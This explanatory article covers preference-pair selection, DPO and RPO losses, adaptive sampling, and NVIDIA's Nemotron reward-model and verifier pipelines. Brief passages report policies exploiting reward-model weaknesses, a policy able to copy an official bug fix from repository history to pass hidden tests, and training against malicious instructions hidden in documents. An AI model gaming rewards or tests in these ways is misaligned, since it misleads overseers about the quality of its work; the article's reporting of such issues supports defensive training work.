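Developers commonly draw five responses per prompt to build preference pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that drawing more is not an easy improvement when the highest-scoring response is paired with the lowest-scoring one, even though the best of 200 responses should be better than the best of five.

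The researchers used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two of them, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on a public set of dialogues. The other two were the instruction-tuned versions released by Meta and Mistral. Each model wrote up to 200 responses per prompt, and a public reward model called ArmoRM scored them. The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to 805 questions against answers from a GPT-4 model. The researchers relied mostly on the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

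Before DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.75%. Training on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses raised it to 31.86% when each pair was chosen from two responses, 45.23% with five, and 46.88% with 20. The win rate then fell to 42.98% with 60 responses and 42.01% with 400. For the Llama-3-8B model that the researchers fine-tuned themselves, results fluctuated without a clear gain. Mistral's instruction-tuned model improved slightly before it declined.

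To find out which response in the pair caused the problem, the researchers took 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation of their scores. They picked seven of these responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and those nearest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They built a separate dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained each of the four models on each dataset, for a total of 84 training runs.

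In most cases, the best pairing had a chosen response near two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected response near two below. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.18%, about three points more than the usual rule with five responses and five points more than that rule with 200 (43.11%). Using the highest-scoring response as the chosen one made almost no difference (48.12%), so the main problem with the usual rule was its choice of rejected response. Narrow margins did much worse. Pairing a chosen response near two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected response near one above gave a win rate of 34.63%.

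The researchers repeated 11 of the pairings on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt. The table gives the length-controlled win rates (SD is standard deviation).

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: near mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Near mean − 2 SD | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near mean − 1 SD | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near mean + 1 SD | 42.3% | 35.2% |
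| Near mean + 2 SD | 28.4% | – |

When the chosen response had the highest score, rejected responses scoring anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below the mean worked about equally well. If each of the 805 questions counted as a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so differences of less than a point could easily be chance. The seven-point drop from rejecting the lowest-scoring response is much harder to attribute to chance. These results are better evidence for avoiding rejected responses at the top and bottom of the range than for choosing one exactly two standard deviations below the mean.

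### The lowest of five random draws

A rule based on standard deviations needs many samples. The eight example scores have a standard deviation of 1.07, so two standard deviations below their mean is −1.65. The rule selects the response nearest that value, which is the outlier at −2.0, because that one score greatly increases the standard deviation.

Xiao and colleagues therefore propose a simpler rule. The chosen response is the highest-scoring of all the candidates, and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of five drawn at random. If the five draws score 1.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the chosen response scores 1.9 and the rejected one 0.1, a margin of 1.8. With eight candidates, the five draws include the −2.0 response 62.5% of the time, which gives the same pair as the usual rule. With 200 candidates, they include the lowest-scoring response only 2.5% of the time.

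The researchers describe the lowest of five as a substitute for the response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is expected to fall only about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but the table suggests that the difference hardly matters. Under the new rule, win rates rose fairly steadily in all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. When a reward model from the Skywork series replaced ArmoRM, performance also rose and then levelled off.

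Most of this evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2, and the gains look smaller elsewhere. On Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended prompts, a model trained on pairs of the highest-scoring response of 400 and one near two standard deviations below the mean won 37.3% of comparisons, against 34.5% with highest–lowest pairs. Meng, Xia and Chen had earlier reported 35.2% on Arena-Hard and 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 for ordinary five-sample DPO on the same model. The length-controlled gain over that baseline on AlpacaEval 2 is less than one point.

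Extra samples also did little to improve knowledge or reasoning. Under the lowest-of-five rule, increasing the number of samples from 5 to 200 changed accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76.9% to 77.3%, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 40.6% to 39.7%. The main study used only one training run per model and pairing, so its results don't show how much scores vary from run to run. A developer with a much larger model should test the rule before relying on it.

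### Why a very low score may teach little

Among six datasets that all used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, pairing it with the lowest-scoring response gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. If the −2.0 response breaks off halfway through, the policy can distinguish it from the 1.9 response by its missing ending alone. The policy probably already finished most of its answers before this training. The 0.1 response is complete, so distinguishing it from the 1.9 response requires learning something about what makes a complete answer good.

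The paper also gives a mathematical argument. For a large number n of normally distributed scores with standard deviation s, the expected difference between the highest and lowest is roughly 2s√(2 ln n). The margin therefore grows with n, and the log-sigmoid is almost flat at large margins, so these pairs give little learning signal. The argument is incomplete because DPO's loss contains the policy's implied scores, not the reward model's. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implied margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, however far apart its reward-model scores are. The argument works only if the policy quickly learns to separate the extreme pairs, which the low training loss suggests it does.

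DPO's loss has another weakness that may contribute. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, show that training can lower the loss just by making the rejected response very unlikely, without making the chosen one more likely. For example, a reference model might write the chosen response with probability 0.4 and the rejected one with probability 0.1, and training might change these to 0.2 and 0.001. The ratio between them rises from 4 to 200 and, with β = 1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.02, but the policy now writes the chosen response half as often. The probability taken from the two responses goes to responses outside the pair, which may be better or worse.

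An obviously bad response seems like the easiest kind to suppress in this way, though Cho and colleagues did not study extreme scores specifically. Their remedy mixes some of the reference model's probability into the rejected response's term in the loss. This sets a lower bound on the term, so the loss can reach its minimum only if the chosen response also becomes more likely.

Other research seems to favor narrow gaps. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) took four existing preference datasets and kept only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap between DPO's implied scores, calculated with a model that had already been preference-trained. They reason that a pair's weight in the gradient is highest when the gap is near zero and vanishes when it is large. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the selected tenth had a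 higher length-controlled win rate than one trained on the full data for three of the datasets, and about the same rate for the fourth. Using less data may explain part of this, since on one dataset even a random tenth did better than the full set (19.6% against 18.1%, with 20.6% for the selected tenth).

The two findings are compatible if they differ because of where the labels come from. Qi and colleagues started with pairs that people or automated judges had already labelled, and used the gap only to choose among them. Hard pairs may be valuable when their labels are right, but a reward model that supplies the labels itself is most likely to mislabel the pairs with the narrowest margins. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a margin of 0.7 leaves a 33% chance that a judge would prefer the rejected response, compared with 14% for a margin of 1.8 and 2% for 3.9.

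### Losses that use the score margin

DPO uses the reward model's scores only to decide which response in a pair is preferred, so at the start of training a pair scored 1.9 and 1.2 has the same effect as a pair scored 1.9 and −2.0. In both cases, the loss keeps falling as the policy separates the two responses, no matter how far apart they already are.

When NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B with DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses both fell, even when the chosen responses were good. Long training also improved some benchmarks at the expense of others. NVIDIA added a small SFT loss on the chosen response to raise its probability directly. This loss trains the model to imitate the chosen response, so the response should be good in itself, not just better than a poor alternative. For prompts without an answer key, NVIDIA therefore used its reward model to keep only pairs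 with high-quality chosen responses, which left 160,000 pairs.

It then developed reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which uses the size of the margin. Let a be the implied margin, meaning the difference between the policy's implied scores for the chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_l to prompt x:

a = β ln[π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

Here π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. Let b be the reward model's margin multiplied by a constant η:

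b = η [r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_l)].

The RPO loss measures how far a is from b:

loss = σ(b) ln[σ(b)/σ(a)] + (1 − σ(b)) ln[(1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a))].

The sigmoid σ converts each of the two margins into a win probability, and the loss is the KL divergence between the Bernoulli distributions with those probabilities. It is zero when the policy's implied margin equals the reward model's scaled margin, and it grows as the implied margin moves away from that value in either direction.

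The size of the loss's slope with respect to the implied margin measures how strongly each pair pushes the policy. For RPO it is |σ(b) − σ(a)|, and for DPO it is 1 − σ(a), the same expression with σ(b) replaced by 1. At the start of training a is zero, so σ(a) is 0.5. NVIDIA set η to 1, which gives the following values for three pairs from the eight candidates.

| Pair | Margin | Target probability in RPO | Initial push, RPO | Initial push, DPO |
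|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1.9 and −2.0 | 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The response that scored 1.2 is the second-best of the eight. DPO keeps pushing the policy away from it, driving the implied probability that the chosen response is preferred towards 1. NVIDIA describes this as "unlearning" a good response. RPO pushes a third as hard at first and stops once the implied margin reaches 0.7. If training on other examples raises the margin above 0.7, RPO lowers it.

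RPO changes little for the pair with the −2.0 response, because its target of 0.98 is close to DPO's target of 1. RPO therefore protects good rejected responses, but there is still reason to avoid using extremely bad ones.

RPO also depends more heavily on the reward model than DPO does. DPO only needs the reward model to put the two responses in the right order, while RPO copies the margin, including any error in it. If the 1.9 response earned half a point just for being long, its margin over the 1.2 response should be 0.2 instead of 0.7, and the target should be 0.55 instead of 0.67. DPO would be unaffected because the order of the pair is right in both cases.

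The scale of the scores also matters. NVIDIA's reward model was trained to predict ratings, not win probabilities, so a margin of 1.8 does not necessarily correspond to an 86% chance of winning. A developer can correct for this by adjusting η. With η = 2, for example, the margin of 0.7 would have a target of 0.80. The constant β sets how far the policy must move to reach the target. For an implied margin of 1.8, the log-probability ratio between the responses must shift by 1.8 nats when β is 1 and by 18 nats when β is 0.1.

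NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO on 300,000 pairs with a looser quality filter. Each round started from the previous round's model and used it as the reference model. Most benchmark scores rose, but the model had already been trained with DPO and the dataset was larger, so the gains can't all be attributed to the RPO loss.

### Deciding when to stop sampling

None of these rules specifies how many responses to draw for each prompt. A fixed number wastes computation on prompts where every response is about equally good, and may be too small where quality varies widely. In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) decide after each new response whether another is likely to be worth the extra computation.

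The developer sets a penalty c for each response, in the same units as the reward score, and tries to maximise the best score minus c times the number of responses drawn. If the developer knew the distribution of scores, they could simply keep drawing responses as long as the next one was expected to improve the best score so far by more than c. Suppose scores are normally distributed with the example's mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 1.07, and c is 0.1. When the best score so far is 1.0, one more response improves it by 0.22 points on average, so sampling continues. Once a response has scored 1.9, the expected improvement is only 0.05 points, so sampling stops.

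In practice the distribution is unknown and differs from prompt to prompt. BEACON assumes it is normal, draws three responses to get a first estimate of its mean and spread, and updates the estimate with each new score. It then uses a precomputed table to check whether the expected gain from continuing, given the remaining budget, still exceeds the cost. Very low outliers like the −2.0 response would make the scores look more spread out than they are near the top, so when BEACON updates the estimate, it replaces any score below the lowest 1% of its predicted range with the current mean.

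Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with always drawing 32 responses and keeping the best. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.0% accuracy with 6.5 responses per problem, against 55.2% with 32. The smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B averaged 32.8% with 15.8 responses, against 33.4% with 32. The loss was somewhat larger on AlpacaEval 2, where Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 36.0% to 33.5% with an average of 7.8 responses. The method avoids much of the sampling with a small loss of quality, provided the scores are sound. If a flawed response gets a high score by mistake, BEACON is likely to stop there.

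Sampling responses one at a time is slower than sampling them all together, although a pipeline can work on many prompts at once. In one test, batches of four made sampling 2.3 times as fast and raised the average number of responses only from 15.8 to 17.2.

The researchers also used BEACON to build preference pairs over seven rounds of DPO. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B wrote responses to problems from a training set of 7,500, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each problem formed a pair. One version always drew 16 responses per problem, while in the other BEACON set the number, from 3 to 16. The two versions had similar accuracy, and the average number of responses drawn with BEACON fell during training.

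However, the comparison favours BEACON because the two versions used different scores. The version with 16 responses used the reward model's score alone. The BEACON version adjusted that score according to whether the final answer was correct, for example by doubling a positive score for a right answer and halving it for a wrong one. BEACON's pairs therefore also drew on an answer key, which may have made up for some of the responses BEACON skipped.

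## A complete pipeline, step by step: Nemotron-4 340B and its successors

In 2024 NVIDIA published the whole alignment process for Nemotron-4 340B, including the instructions it used to generate prompts. NVIDIA aligned its later models differently, but this example still shows how filtering, ranking and preference training work together in one model.

Human annotators supplied about 20,000 examples. Half went into SFT, and the other half, the HelpSteer2 dataset, was used to train the reward model and in preference training. NVIDIA says that over 98% of the alignment data was synthetic, which is consistent with the dataset sizes. SFT used 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 general ones, DPO used 160,000 preference pairs, and RPO, the loss that trains the model to match the reward model's margin, used 300,000. If these sets don't overlap, they total 1.46 million examples, and 20,000 is 1.4%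 of that.

More than half of the total is code, which the reward model didn't select. A language model produced variations on a small set of coding problems, and a language model also checked whether each new problem and solution were correct. The pipeline used the reward model for the dialogues and the preference pairs.

### Where the prompts came from

Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model from Mistral, wrote the synthetic prompts. It first listed broad topics and then subtopics. Together with some topics collected by hand, these came to about 3,000. For each topic it wrote questions, such as "What is machine learning?" These were usually very short, so it then rewrote them to be more specific. It produced writing tasks in the same way. For questions about a given text, it received web documents and wrote an instruction for each, such as a request for a summary. It wrote mathematics and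 coding problems from about 17,000 mathematical and 12,000 Python keywords.

NVIDIA gave some of these prompts requirements that a program can check, such as "Your response should have three paragraphs." It also built two-turn prompts, which contain a question, an answer and a follow-up question, because most preference data covers only single questions.

Real prompts came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. NVIDIA split all the prompts into separate sets for SFT and preference training. It removed potentially unsafe LMSYS prompts from the SFT set, where the policy would imitate whatever the generator wrote in reply, but kept them in the preference set, where the policy could learn to tell safe responses from unsafe ones.

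### Choosing the dialogues and the pairs

For SFT, a language model expanded the prompts into three-turn dialogues, and NVIDIA discarded dialogues that the reward model scored below a threshold. For preference training, several intermediate versions of the model answered each prompt, which gave a wide range of responses. NVIDIA also made harder pairs by sampling several responses from its best model at the time, since responses from one strong model are likely to be closer in quality.

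Some prompts had an objective test. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K and the harder ones in the MATH dataset came with answers, and a Python program could check requirements such as the number of paragraphs. For these prompts, a correct response became the chosen one and an incorrect response the rejected one. This method is reliable, but it judges only what the test covers. If the prompt asks for a three-paragraph essay, a dull essay with three paragraphs ranks above a better one with four.

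Most prompts had no such test. For these, NVIDIA at first asked a language model to compare two responses, then asked again with their order reversed, and kept the pair only if the two verdicts agreed. It later switched to Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which had scored 0.87 on difficult chat comparisons, compared with 0.54 for the language-model judge.

The reward model also filtered both sets of pairs for quality, and in RPO its scores set the margin that the policy was trained to match. For a typical chat prompt, one network's scores therefore determined which response ranked higher, whether the pair was kept and how far apart training should push the two responses. If the network wrongly gave higher scores to confident language, for example, the error could affect all three.

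### A student that overtook its teacher

NVIDIA aligned the model while pretraining was still under way. In the first iteration, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct generated the dialogues and preference data, which NVIDIA used to train an early checkpoint of the 340-billion-parameter base model. The resulting model was better than Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, so NVIDIA used it to generate the data for the second iteration and trained a later checkpoint of the base model on that data.

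A student can overtake the teacher whose answers it learns from. NVIDIA attributes this to the student's better base model. Even the early checkpoint outperformed Mixtral's base model before either had conversational training. Alignment data mostly teaches a model how to use what it learned in pretraining, for example by answering questions directly and keeping to the requested format, so a student can learn the format from Mixtral's answers and apply it to facts that Mixtral never learned.

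Selection probably helped too. A student that imitates only the dialogues that score above a threshold learns from better examples than its teacher produces on average. Preference training also trains the student to favour the better of two responses, which doesn't limit it to copying either one.

NVIDIA describes the process as a flywheel, in which improving either the base model or the data improves the aligned model. However, the base checkpoint and the generator both changed between iterations, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The process also depended on a supply of stronger base models, so a developer who repeats it with a fixed base model can gain only from better data.

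### What each stage added

NVIDIA measured the final model after every stage of training. In the table, MT-Bench is a conversation test that GPT-4-Turbo grades out of ten, and the other figures are percentages. MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval tests coding, and IFEval tests whether a response meets requirements that a program can check. The IFEval figure is the strict prompt-level score.

| Benchmark | Code SFT | General SFT | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
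|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 6.79 | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 72.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 70.7 | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 46.4 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

DPO had little effect, and the MT-Bench score fell slightly. Three rounds of RPO then raised MT-Bench from 7.90 to 8.22 and IFEval from 61.7% to 79.9%. Most of the improvement on both came in the first round. In the third, MT-Bench fell slightly and IFEval did not change.

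These figures can't show what the reward model contributed, because every run used it. A fair test would repeat the training with the same prompts and responses but let a language-model judge label the pairs, or skip the quality filter.

The reward model may have contributed least to the largest gain, which was on IFEval. NVIDIA took its checkable requirements from the paper that introduced IFEval, so the training prompts resembled the test, and it used a program to decide which responses to those prompts were correct. The preference data also included GSM8K's own training problems and their answers. On MT-Bench, which is closer to the open-ended chat that the reward model had to judge, all of the preference training together raised the SFT model's score by 0.23 points, from 7.99 to 8.22.

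### A reward model that learns to reason

By the end of 2025, NVIDIA was using reward models during reinforcement learning to judge the policy's newest responses directly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a policy with 31.6 billion parameters, about 3.2 billion of them active per token. NVIDIA made its much larger reward model by training Qwen3-235B, an open model that already writes out its reasoning, to compare responses.

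The judge receives a conversation and two candidate responses. It writes about the strengths and weaknesses of each response, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (response 1 is far better) to 6 (response 2 is far better). The training data came from HelpSteer3 (a successor to HelpSteer2), votes by users of a public site for comparing chatbots, and synthetic safety examples. Each pair appeared in both orders to keep the judge from favouring a response because of its position.

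The judge itself learned by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

R = −10F − |p₁ − g₁| − |p₂ − g₂| − |p_r − g_r|.

F is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. The p terms are the judge's two scores and its ranking, and the g terms are the correct values from the data. If the correct scores are 4 and 2 and the correct ranking is 2, a judgement with scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 gets a reward of −2. A judgement with scores of 3 and 4 and a ranking of 5 gets −6, and a perfect judgement gets 0.

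The judge makes eight attempts at each example. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes attempts with above-average reward for the group more likely and the others less likely. The reward contains no term for the reasoning itself, so training favours any reasoning that tends to end in accurate scores. The less successful reasoning judges in *HelpSteer2-Preference* were instead trained to imitate annotators' explanations.

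*Nemotron 3 Nano* cites other groups' research for the claim that generative reward models handle unfamiliar responses better than Bradley–Terry models do, which should make them harder to exploit. It also reports that the judge improved on two public benchmarks and an internal test during training. These results are evidence that the training worked, but they don't show how much better the policy became than it would have been with a scalar model that needs less compute.

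### Sixteen responses in a circle

In the next stage, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt and the judge compares them in pairs, writing out its reasoning each time. NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each one only with the next, which takes 16 judgements per prompt instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. Each response appears in two comparisons, once as the first response shown and once as the second.

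A response's base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. If it scores 4 against one neighbour and 5 against the other, its base reward is 4.5. When a comparison gives both responses the same score, the ranking breaks the tie. The first response gains 3.5 minus the ranking, and the second loses the same amount. If both score 4 and the ranking is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5.

The tie-break can produce odd results. With a ranking of 2, the tied responses end up three points apart, at 5.5 and 2.5, whereas responses originally scored 4 and 3 stay one point apart whatever the ranking.

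GRPO also trains the policy, and it subtracts the average reward of the 16 responses to a prompt from each response's reward. The judge can therefore give lower scores overall on one prompt than on another without distorting the training.

### Making long responses pay

With the base reward alone, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, which comes before the answer and was not shown to the judge. NVIDIA distinguishes this from reward hacking. The policy seems to have learned to reason for longer because doing so produced better answers, as it does in mathematics, but the extra computation is hard to justify for everyday chat.

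NVIDIA's remedy compares lengths within each group of responses. The shortest answer gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others fall in between:

w = 1 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

NVIDIA subtracts the group's average weight, multiplies the result by 0.5 and adds it to the base reward. It adjusts separately for the length of the reasoning, using the same multiplier. For answers of 100, 200, 300 and 500 tokens, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.56, and the adjustments are +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28.

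Because the comparison covers only responses to the same prompt, a question that needs a long answer carries no general penalty. But the shortest and longest answers always end up half a point apart, even if they are 100 and 105 tokens long. When the judge gives all the responses similar scores, small differences in length may decide which ones training reinforces.

A second device is a bonus for concise, high-quality responses. The response with the shortest reasoning gains 0.5 if its base reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, and the same rule applies to the response with the shortest answer. If the shortest response falls below that threshold, no response gets the bonus, so the policy can't earn it through brevity alone.

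Together, these terms are large relative to the 1-to-5 scale. A response that is the shortest in both respects gains one point over a response that is the longest in both, or two points if it also earns both bonuses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. That figure reflects the combined effect of the adjustment and the bonus.

### What verifiers have taken over

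NVIDIA used the reward model in only one stage of Nemotron 3 Nano's reinforcement learning. One stage before it and one after used verifiable rewards. Their environments, NVIDIA's term for sets of tasks with their checks, contained roughly 350,000 tasks, including competition mathematics, programming, multiple-choice science questions and office work with simulated tools. For the office tasks, a program compared the final state of a database with the correct one. Only about 15,000 tasks, on subtle instructions and long documents, used a language model as judge.

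*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from the same base model as Nemotron 3 Nano and used the same type of generative reward model, but only in a stage of about 30 training steps. It compared all 120 pairs of responses for each prompt to get a better signal, and kept the length adjustment and the bonus. With 128 prompts per step, this took 15,360 comparisons per step, against 2,048 with the circle.

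They also removed a reward model from a stage where their previous system had used one. For training on instructions such as word limits, they now rely on programs alone, so they don't have to run the reward model. This stage can make responses less appealing to human judges, but the later stage with the reward model makes them appealing again. The order matters because the later stage hardly affects how well the policy follows instructions.

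Like the reward model, the KL penalty is used less in later pipelines. Yang and colleagues set it to zero for instruction following, long documents, and a mixed stage of science questions, tool use and structured output. In the stage that uses the reward model, they kept a small penalty, with a coefficient of 0.03, which they say is meant to preserve the policy's other abilities. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which calls training on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards a standard stage, also uses no KL penalty.

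Verifiers can require a lot of computation, and they can't check everything. Running the tests for one step of code training took Yang and colleagues about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. Many of their software-repair tasks had no environment in which the code could run, so they used a general language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge the repairs instead. A verifier also checks only what it has been programmed to check. One environment used to train Nemotron 3 Nano rewarded output in the required data format even if the content was wrong.

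*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) shows how a policy could cheat even when the test was sound. Its software-engineering tasks came from real code repositories, and hidden tests checked whether the policy had fixed a bug. The repository's history sometimes still contained the official fix, which the policy could copy. To prevent this, NVIDIA deleted all later changes from the copies it used for training and blocked the commands that could download them again.

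Across NVIDIA's reports on these models and on Nemotron 3.5 Super, rewards come from the following sources.

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Competitive programming | A program that runs tests |
| Fixing bugs in a code repository | Hidden tests, or a language-model judge if the code cannot run |
| Mathematics and science questions | An answer key, sometimes with a language model to decide whether two answers match |
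| Word limits and data formats | A program |
| Office work with tools | A comparison with the correct final database |
| Ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document | A program that looks for the forbidden action |
| Subtle instructions, questions on long documents | A language-model judge |
| Open-ended chat | A trained generative reward model |

### Where the reward model remains

Chat is the main remaining use for trained reward models, and NVIDIA has kept investing in them. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a separate stage of training on human preferences, after the verifiable tasks, to improve robustness and general interaction quality. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model, especially when it is smaller than the policy. Reasoning judges reduced the problem but still failed in a substantial number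 of cases, so NVIDIA built a new judge from Ultra and trained it on more data.

The new judge can also follow principles that a developer supplies. After each round of training, NVIDIA tests the policy on internal chat benchmarks, looks for weaknesses and collects data to address them. It can then change the principles without retraining the judge. The judge scores the responses under each principle and gives an overall score, but only the overall score is used to train the policy.

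Ultra's pipeline still uses a reward model to build data in the older way. For multi-turn chat, the open model GLM-5 writes several responses to each prompt, and a generative reward model picks the best one for SFT. GLM-5 also plays the user and continues the conversation. NVIDIA deliberately includes some earlier replies that are not the best available and trains the policy to imitate only the last reply, so the policy practices recovering from a poor start. For mathematics, NVIDIA uses a language model to check solutions against the reference answer and keeps those it judges to match.

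Much of the reward model's influence now reaches the final model through teacher models. NVIDIA trains separate specialists for chat, software engineering, science and other areas, then combines them into one student model by on-policy distillation. The student writes a response, and the specialist for that area computes the probability of each token. The training signal is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's. If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69, and training makes the student more likely to produce that token.

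This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a reward model gives one score for a whole response. Yang and colleagues tested it on the difficult prompts in a chat benchmark, starting from a score of 71.5. Distillation from specialists, including one trained with the reward model, reached 85.5 after 52 steps, while direct training with the reward model reached 80.7 after 160. These step counts exclude the specialists' training, so the comparison is better evidence about how to pass a reward model's judgements to another model than about how to do without them.

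In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the specialist trained mainly with a reward model handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second, or about 27% overall. Before distillation, a single stage used both verifiers and reward models, and the system sent each response to whichever suited its task.

NVIDIA also dropped the circle of comparisons for this specialist. The judge compares every response with one fixed response from another open model, Gemma 4 31B, and the reward is the average of the judge's scores on separate criteria. Because all 16 responses to a prompt are compared with the same response, their rewards no longer depend on which neighbours they happen to have. The scores may later bunch together at the top, though, if the policy improves so much that it nearly always wins.

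A finished reward model can help train several policies. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) used the judge developed for Ultra, trained to reason more briefly, before moving on to software and tool-use tasks.

Other developers have adopted parts of this design. *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, describes six specialists trained by reinforcement learning across 13 "verifier domains" and a seventh, for software engineering, trained by SFT. The skills it lists include reasoning, tool use and instruction following, but not open-ended chat. A "verifier" here may be a language model, because Motif uses NVIDIA's library of training environments, some of which rely on a language model to judge answers. Motif also built its SFT data mainly from NVIDIA's public Nemotron datasets. If NVIDIA used reward models to select any of the responses in those datasets, the reward models' preferences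 may have passed into Motif 3.

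## What a separate reward model adds over the alternatives

NVIDIA kept building reward models even after it had switched most of its reinforcement learning to verifiers. Each reward model needs preference data, training, testing and hardware to run on, so a developer may reasonably want to do without one. The developer could instead run DPO on existing preference pairs, prompt a general language model to act as judge, have the policy grade its own responses, or check the responses with a program.

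### The reward inside a DPO policy

A policy trained with DPO already contains a reward model of a kind, in the form of its implied scores. Written as a formula, the best policy π* under the KL-constrained objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x. Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

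r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x).

In the earlier example with β = 1, if A scores 1 and B scores 0, Z is 0.5e + 0.5 = 1.86, and its logarithm is 0.62. Adding 0.62 to the implied scores of 0.38 and −0.62 recovers the original 1 and 0. Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text, but Z cancels within each pair, so DPO doesn't need it.

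Researchers call the first term, β times the log ratio, the implicit reward, and call a separately trained reward model explicit. Computing an implicit reward takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference model. The log ratio is a sum over the tokens of the response, so it shows how much each token contributed, while a linear head at the end of the response gives only a total score.

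Qi and colleagues used this scorer to select the hardest tenth of existing preference data. That tenth outperformed the full dataset in more than 67.5% of comparisons across reward-model training and DPO. The method needs only an aligned model and the version that preceded its preference training.

But a pipeline needs a scorer that works on new prompts and new responses. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO would generalise compared with an explicit reward function. Their first results suggested that the two approaches did about equally well, but they called for a fuller study.

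### Familiar meaning in unfamiliar words

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, using three base models with 2 or 7 billion parameters. The two performed about equally well on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model did better more than 90% of the time. The implicit model's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

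The researchers also changed one thing at a time. In one test, the prompts stayed the same but a different language model wrote the responses. In another, models trained on summaries of Reddit posts judged summaries of news articles. The explicit model did better on both. A synthetic-data loop involves both kinds of change, because the policy that writes the responses keeps improving and developers keep adding prompts.

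*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a likely cause. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings, while the implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Suppose a policy can open its answer with "Yes", "Certainly", "No" or "Never", each with probability 0.25, and every training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". Training might move the probabilities to 0.70 for "Yes", 0.02 for "No" and 0.14 for each of the others. With β = 1, "Certainly" and "Never" both have an implicit reward of ln(0.14/0.25) = −0.58, so training has not taught the policy which of them is better.

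Razin and colleagues prove this result for one-token responses when training changes only the model's last layer. They also show that implicit models can do worse than chance on longer responses. They trained both kinds of model to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases of those phrases. The explicit models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly, because raising the probability of one phrase had lowered the probability of others with the same meaning.

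They then tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on realistic data. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
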